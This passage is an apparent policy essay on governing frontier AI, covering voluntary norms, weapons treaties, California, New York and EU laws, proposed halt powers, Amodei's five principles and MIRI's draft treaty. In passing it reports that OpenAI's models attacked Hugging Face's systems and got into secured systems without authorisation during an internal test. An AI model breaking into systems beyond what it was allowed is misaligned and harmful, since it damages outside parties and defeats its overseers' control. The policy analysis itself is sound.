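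An industry body might help this practice spread. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons from aviation and nuclear power for groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, and argues that such groups can reduce risks by using companies' own expertise. According to Lawfare, every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to the forum, but it has no legal authority and cannot make anyone join. It also lacks the backing of an insurer or regulator, which the nuclear industry's INPO has. AI companies would be harder to organise than utilities, because they compete fiercely and an inspector on loan from a rival would see valuable secrets. The Deepwater Horizon commission expected trade secrets and antitrust law to cause similar problems in the oil industry.

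Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a more powerful body, modelled on the organisation that polices American stockbrokers under a federal regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports that companies would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. The White House was reviewing a similar plan. Like the DNA companies, some AI developers are asking for rules that would also bind their less careful competitors.

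The norm of restricting access to dangerous models is still emerging. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all vet users before giving them access to some advanced capabilities. The Mythos decision gave advocates of the norm a prominent but ambiguous precedent, since the public got a model of the same class nine weeks later, with safeguards that other developers might not copy.

Excuses also provide little evidence of a norm. Security researchers and rival executives criticise the publication of powerful open-weight models, but the developers generally present it as a public benefit rather than something they need to justify. Zhipu faced no obvious consequences from its customers or peers when it published the weights of GLM-5.3. As with DNA orders, a large majority of careful suppliers would not be enough.

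A clearer rule would make breaches easier to condemn. For instance, developers might agree that nobody should give unvetted users a model without safeguards that can complete the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack. The open-weight model Kimi K3 has already completed it, so the rule would need a higher threshold to restrict capabilities that are not already widely available. Cloud providers and large customers could then each decide separately not to host or buy models from a developer that broke the rule, though none is known to have refused a model on those grounds.

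## Deciding what needs a formal prohibition

Norms work only on companies that care what others think of them. A formal prohibition also applies to companies that don't, but governments have to adopt and enforce it, often against companies that understand their models much better than officials do. A badly designed prohibition may achieve less than a voluntary commitment that a company keeps.

### What a binding rule adds and what it costs

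| | Voluntary commitment | National statute | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Companies that promised | Every company that fits the definition and does business in the country | States that join, which must then bind their own companies |
| How to leave | Publish a new version | Persuade the legislature, or stop doing business there | Give notice, which takes 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
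| Inspection | By invitation | Only if the statute provides for it | Only if the treaty creates inspectors |
| Penalty | Criticism, and occasionally a lawsuit | Fines, orders to stop, sometimes prison | Pressure from other states |
| Time to set up | Days or weeks | Months or years | Often a decade or more |
| Time to revise | Days | Months or years, unless an agency sets the details | Years, unless members can amend a technical annex |

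Anthropic withheld Mythos without needing anyone's permission. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on frontier models until August 2026.

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, treat the hardness of law as a matter of degree, measured on three scales: obligation (whether the rule binds), precision (how clearly it sets out what to do) and delegation (whether the parties give someone else the power to interpret and enforce it). Law is hard when it is high on all three, and it softens as any of them weakens.

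Abbott and Snidal were writing mainly about agreements between states, but the trade-offs are similar for companies. Hard law makes a promise easier to believe, because the consequences of breaking it are worse, and a court or agency can fill the gaps the drafters left. It also takes longer to negotiate, and the parties give up control over decisions they may care about a great deal. If nobody understands the problem yet, the parties may commit to the wrong solution. Soft law is quicker to agree on and easier to correct, so Abbott and Snidal think it is often the better choice under uncertainty, and sometimes a step towards harder law.

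A statute can be soft if its requirements are vague. The AI Act creates a legal obligation but leaves open how far a company must reduce a risk, whereas Anthropic's 14-day rule is precise but creates no legal obligation. A company would find it easier to argue that it had complied with the Act than that 12 days satisfied the 14-day rule.

### Two weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but created no inspectorate. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

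In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments had no right to inspect the plant. The Soviet biological weapons programme came to light largely because one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 with an inspectorate, the OPCW. Its inspectors visit private factories as well as military sites, and plant managers can negotiate what the inspectors see to protect trade secrets. Each member state has to make the treaty's prohibitions part of its own criminal law, so they bind companies, which are not parties to the treaty. Members also restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. The American chemical industry helped design the inspections and supported the treaty,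 partly because its exports would have suffered if the United States had stayed out.

By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared. But inspection did not stop Syria, which joined in 2013. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. In the treaty's first 25 years, no member used its right to demand a surprise inspection of another.

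The two treaties differ in more than their inspections, so comparing them doesn't prove that inspectors made the difference. Producing chemical weapons takes large plants and a lot of material, while a laboratory can make a vaccine or a biological weapon in the same small fermenters. AI resembles biology in that the same chips, and often the same model, can serve good and bad purposes. But training a frontier model takes a very large building full of traceable chips, which is closer to the chemical case.

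Trade secrets also hinder AI inspections, as they did inspections for biological weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed biological weapons inspection system, arguing that it would expose drug companies' secrets without catching violators. Chatham House, a London research institute, sees a similar obstacle to an AI treaty, because China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. It adds that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it could do so by domestic law. It thinks durable international rules may come only after a crisis.

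### What treaties have achieved

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, collected 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 with stronger methods. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters wanted. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not.

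Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice open to negotiators that showed potential to improve the failing treaties. This suggests that an AI treaty without penalties would probably do little, even if it required plenty of reporting. The evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, though, because states choose which treaties to join and accept enforcement more readily when they already intend to comply.

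Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties seemed to work more through socialisation, in which governments come to see certain conduct as normal, than through slow legal processes. A treaty can therefore strengthen a norm, and may need one to work. The good record of trade agreements suggests that an AI treaty might work if it used access to chips as its main reward and penalty, but nobody has tested this.

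### The AI laws in force

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days (24 hours if someone may be about to die or be badly hurt), and protect whistleblowers. They must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. CSIS notes that an earlier version would have banned developers from deploying high-risk models, but legislators removed the ban.

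| Law | Largest fine | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | No |
| European Union, AI Act | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, within the EU |
| United States, export control | Varies | In effect, by barring foreign users |

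Export control, in the last row, is the only power in the table that has stopped a frontier model so far, when the government used it against Fable 5. Congress wrote export control law to keep technology from foreigners, so it does not require officials to test a model or to explain what level of safety would be enough.

The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and order a company to restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market, but developers do not need approval before release. Just Security argues that the AI Act's main weakness is its vagueness, because neither the law nor its compliance guidance says how much a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction. The Commission will therefore have to argue about what the law requires before it can punish a company for failing to comply.

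The fines also deter a fast-growing company less, because they depend on the previous year's turnover. Anthropic took in $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025. If its turnover for the whole year was $5 billion, its maximum fine in 2026 would be $150 million, less than a third of the $511 million that the hypothetical developer in an earlier section gained by releasing a model six weeks early. The maximum in 2027 could exceed $1 billion. An order to leave the European market would cost far more than either fine.

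The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers internal tests like the one in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The exemption fits that case poorly because one of the two models had already been released and the damage happened on another company's computers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. If it does, the outcome may settle whether the Act applies to internal use at all.

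American states are moving towards outside checks. Illinois has made third-party evaluation compulsory, according to CSIS. In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that set standards for independent auditors. CBS News describes the laws as concerning compliance with state law rather than approval of a model. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that California has until January 2029 to set up its register of auditors. If AI development continues at its recent pace, the models they audit will by then be several generations beyond today's.

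### Two bills that failed

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, went much further than anything now in force there. Developers would have had to test their largest models, keep the ability to shut them down completely, and refrain from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The state's attorney general could have sued them. The bill would also have imposed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power.

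Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it applied strict standards to models because of their size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that a smaller specialised model might be just as dangerous. Critics also feared that developers of open-weight models could not comply with the shutdown requirement, since they cannot switch off other people's copies.

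Later evidence supports Newsom's point about size. SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that only three models exceeded 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Anthropic, which had just withheld the most dangerous model anyone had announced, had none. These are outsiders' estimates, and Anthropic has published a framework under SB 53 anyway. But SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after his veto, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold.

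In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. His office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

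The second bill failed in the US Senate on 29 September, the day six companies signed the White House Accord. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. A single senator can block a bill under that procedure (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, did so.

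The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also said federal standards had to deal with the patchwork of state laws.

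About two weeks earlier, another senator had blocked a Republican bill in the same way, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) describes. Members of both parties are concerned about AI, but they have not agreed on a remedy.

### Giving someone authority to halt a model

Just Security proposes a power to pause a model before deployment, which it compares to a bank stress test. A regulator would test the model when the developer wanted to release it widely, and could block the release if the risk was unacceptable. The developer could otherwise train and refine models freely. The power would have given a government the decision that Anthropic made alone about Mythos, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because that began in an internal test.

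The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), one of the bill's two lead sponsors. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, and a final one would generally last up to 90 days but could be renewed.

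Such orders are one answer to the slowness of law, because Congress would decide in advance which official could act, and that official could then do so within days. But they suit emergencies better than gradual dangers. If a model improved a little each month, there might never be a day when the risk became imminent.

A rival House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give similar powers to the Department of Homeland Security. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but it might well not apply to a similar attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill counts only incidents outside structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others.

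The penalties in both bills are much larger than California's. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that defied an emergency order could pay $10 million a day for each violation, or $420 million over six weeks. The Kill Switch Act's maximum of $20 million a day would come to $840 million. Only the second total exceeds the $511 million gain from an early release, although a court could increase the first by finding several violations. The FRONTIER Act also provides for up to ten years in prison for wilful violations, which a company cannot serve on its executives' behalf.

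Congress has passed neither bill. The main dispute is over state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, but under a November summary from Trahan's office, stricter state laws would stand. A Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models would also override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Democrats will control Congress from January, but President Trump can veto what they pass. He promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI on the day of the Accord, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (AP, 2026).

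### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared frontier models to aircraft and asked for a law under which the government could block or reverse a release. By November he also wanted regulators to be able to block training and internal use. Diario TI gives the fullest account of his five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses a new model whenever it starts to train it or use it internally, as well as at release, and reports serious incidents.
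2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for biological, cyber and national security risks and for loss of control.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outsiders access similar to an employee's.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** For the first 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a much more capable new model to advance its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
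5. **Pacing.** A qualified agency sets capability thresholds that no company may pass without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. The fourth principle, the most specific, would make every American rival wait at least four times as long as Anthropic now does voluntarily. It would also remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring with one another. But the law would still need a test for when a new model is "much more capable", and a company could try to avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements instead of one large one.

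Mowshowitz supports mandatory audits but doubts they will be effectively enforced. He argues that the leading companies already test their models, and that the hard part is deciding who judges the results and what happens when a model does badly.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to giving the government power to halt AI models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays his complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would control it. He also thinks the leading companies would write the rules and shut out newcomers. The first complaint is unfair, since Amodei's June essay included a request for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. But the worry is serious, because the government that would hold this power punished Anthropic in 2026 for keeping two limits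 on military use. Any authority to halt models therefore needs narrow grounds, written reasons and quick court review.

Others find the principles far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have introduced a bill that would do this and pause advanced AI development until Congress had created an agency to oversee it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the bill's criteria for superintelligence, including the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation. OpenAI's models did that in July, so a court would need to know how many of the criteria a model had to meet.

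### A draft treaty to stop the race

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders believe superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, has drafted an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of an existing model above 10²³. The draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the leaders' book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. California's threshold for publishing a safety framework is a hundred times higher than the draft's 10²⁴ limit.

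Members would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared sites that a new international agency could inspect. A simple calculation shows why the limit is so low. Sixteen of these chips can perform at most 1.584 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so the time they need to reach the ban on new training is

10²⁴ / (1.584 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years.

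Real training runs use chips much less efficiently, so a hidden group of legal size would take even longer. But the same chips could reach the limit on further training in about 73 days, so someone who had already downloaded a powerful open-weight model could improve it considerably without a declared site, and nothing in the treaty could undo the download.

The draft borrows from existing treaties. Like the OPCW, the agency would have a technical staff, a governing council and the power to carry out challenge inspections. In an emergency, its director could tighten the technical limits at once, which is faster than most treaties allow, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The draft would also deny chips to countries that stayed out, the kind of enforcement that Hoffman and colleagues found promising.

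A treaty this strict would stop the companies' main business, and the two governments that matter most have shown no interest in it. Its drafters consider the danger too urgent for smaller steps. People who think the danger is less certain will see the ban as a very large sacrifice, because it covers any training above the limit unless two thirds of the council approve an exception. Both groups can use the draft as a worked example of what verification would involve.

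### Whether self-regulation prepares for law or delays it

Supporters of voluntary measures often argue that these measures make later legislation possible. CSIS provides some evidence for this, noting that the American state laws that passed closely resemble what the leading companies were already doing, and that their drafters drew on many of the same experts as the European code of practice. Amodei makes a similar case in his June essay. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly which dangers would appear, so he wanted laws that made companies disclose what they found, and stricter rules once the evidence was available.

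But CSIS also shows that California legislators did not revive the full shutdown requirement, New York legislators removed the duty not to deploy, and both states dropped compulsory outside evaluation. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with other states quickly moving towards its lighter approach. Existing practice made disclosure laws easier to pass, but it seems to have done little to help pass laws that would make a company stop.

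The opposite claim is that companies regulate themselves to keep legislators away. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), using survey experiments on American voters, environmental activists and government officials. When companies adopted fairly modest voluntary programmes, all three groups became less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The experiments measured stated support for environmental regulation, but the results fit what happened in Washington in September, when House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the Accord's internal controls and outside reviews and did not commit to any legislation.

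The Accord probably did not cause Warner's bill to fail, though. Cruz gave other reasons, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported early that morning, before the signing, that Cruz's negotiations with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had already stalled. The Accord also includes a statement that it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time". The Accord has not calmed the public either. An AP poll that September found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In December, AP reported that several new bills were circulating.

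Mythos fits both claims. Anthropic's decision to withhold it prompted the White House to consider compulsory review of new models, and the June order set up a voluntary scheme.

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found that American companies cut toxic emissions more where environmental groups had more members, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation. This suggests that companies restrain themselves partly because they might otherwise face a law, so a pledge that removes that threat may also weaken their restraint. Legislators can avoid this by treating a pledge as temporary. Congress could let the Accord's signatories write their minimum standards by 31 January 2027, as planned, and make those standards compulsory a year later unless it passed something better.

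### Sorting the five points of restraint

A formal prohibition is most worthwhile when one company's breach would undo everyone else's restraint, when nobody could reverse the harm, or when competition would keep a company from giving up as much as restraint requires.

| Point of restraint | What practice can hold | What needs compulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Vetting users and cutting them off, while no rival offers the same capability freely | A minimum standard of vetting |
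| Withholding | A finished model, for some months | A power to stop a less careful rival's release |
| Internal use | Monitoring and short waits | Inspection, prompt incident reports and a power to suspend |
| Training | A delay of weeks | A long or shared slowdown |
| Publishing weights | Little, once one capable developer refuses | A ban above a set level of danger |

Restricting access to a dangerous AI system is the form of restraint that least needs to be required by law. The company still earns money from its vetted customers, can correct its mistakes, and has a reason to know who its users are. A detailed law might even do harm by locking in a list of approved defenders that would soon be out of date.

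A company can also voluntarily withhold a finished model from the public for a time, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The case for a law strengthens as rivals catch up, because each company then has to trust the others' judgement as well as its own. A legal power to halt a release would be most useful against a company that had made no promises of restraint.

Voluntary practice may not be enough to govern a company's internal use of AI models, even though many precautions are inexpensive. The people at risk may be outsiders who do not know that the model exists, so they cannot complain about a breach. Compulsory inspection therefore matters more here than a detailed list of forbidden uses, and a law would have to cover tests as well as products.

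Companies can voluntarily delay a training run by a few weeks. A company that delayed for a year or more on its own would fall behind its competitors, and an agreement among several companies to delay could lead to an antitrust suit. A national law would solve both problems for domestic companies but would leave foreign ones free to catch up. Only an agreement between governments, or parallel laws in the United States and China, could make a long slowdown last.

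Publishing model weights is the strongest case for a formal prohibition, because it is irreversible and a single developer, acting alone, can make the weights available to everyone. A ban would also be easy to police, since anyone can see that weights have been published and usually who posted them. It should apply only to models that testing shows to have dangerous capabilities, so that researchers can keep the many open-weight models that do no unusual harm. An American statute could bind Meta and Nvidia, but some of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where only the Chinese government can forbid their publication.
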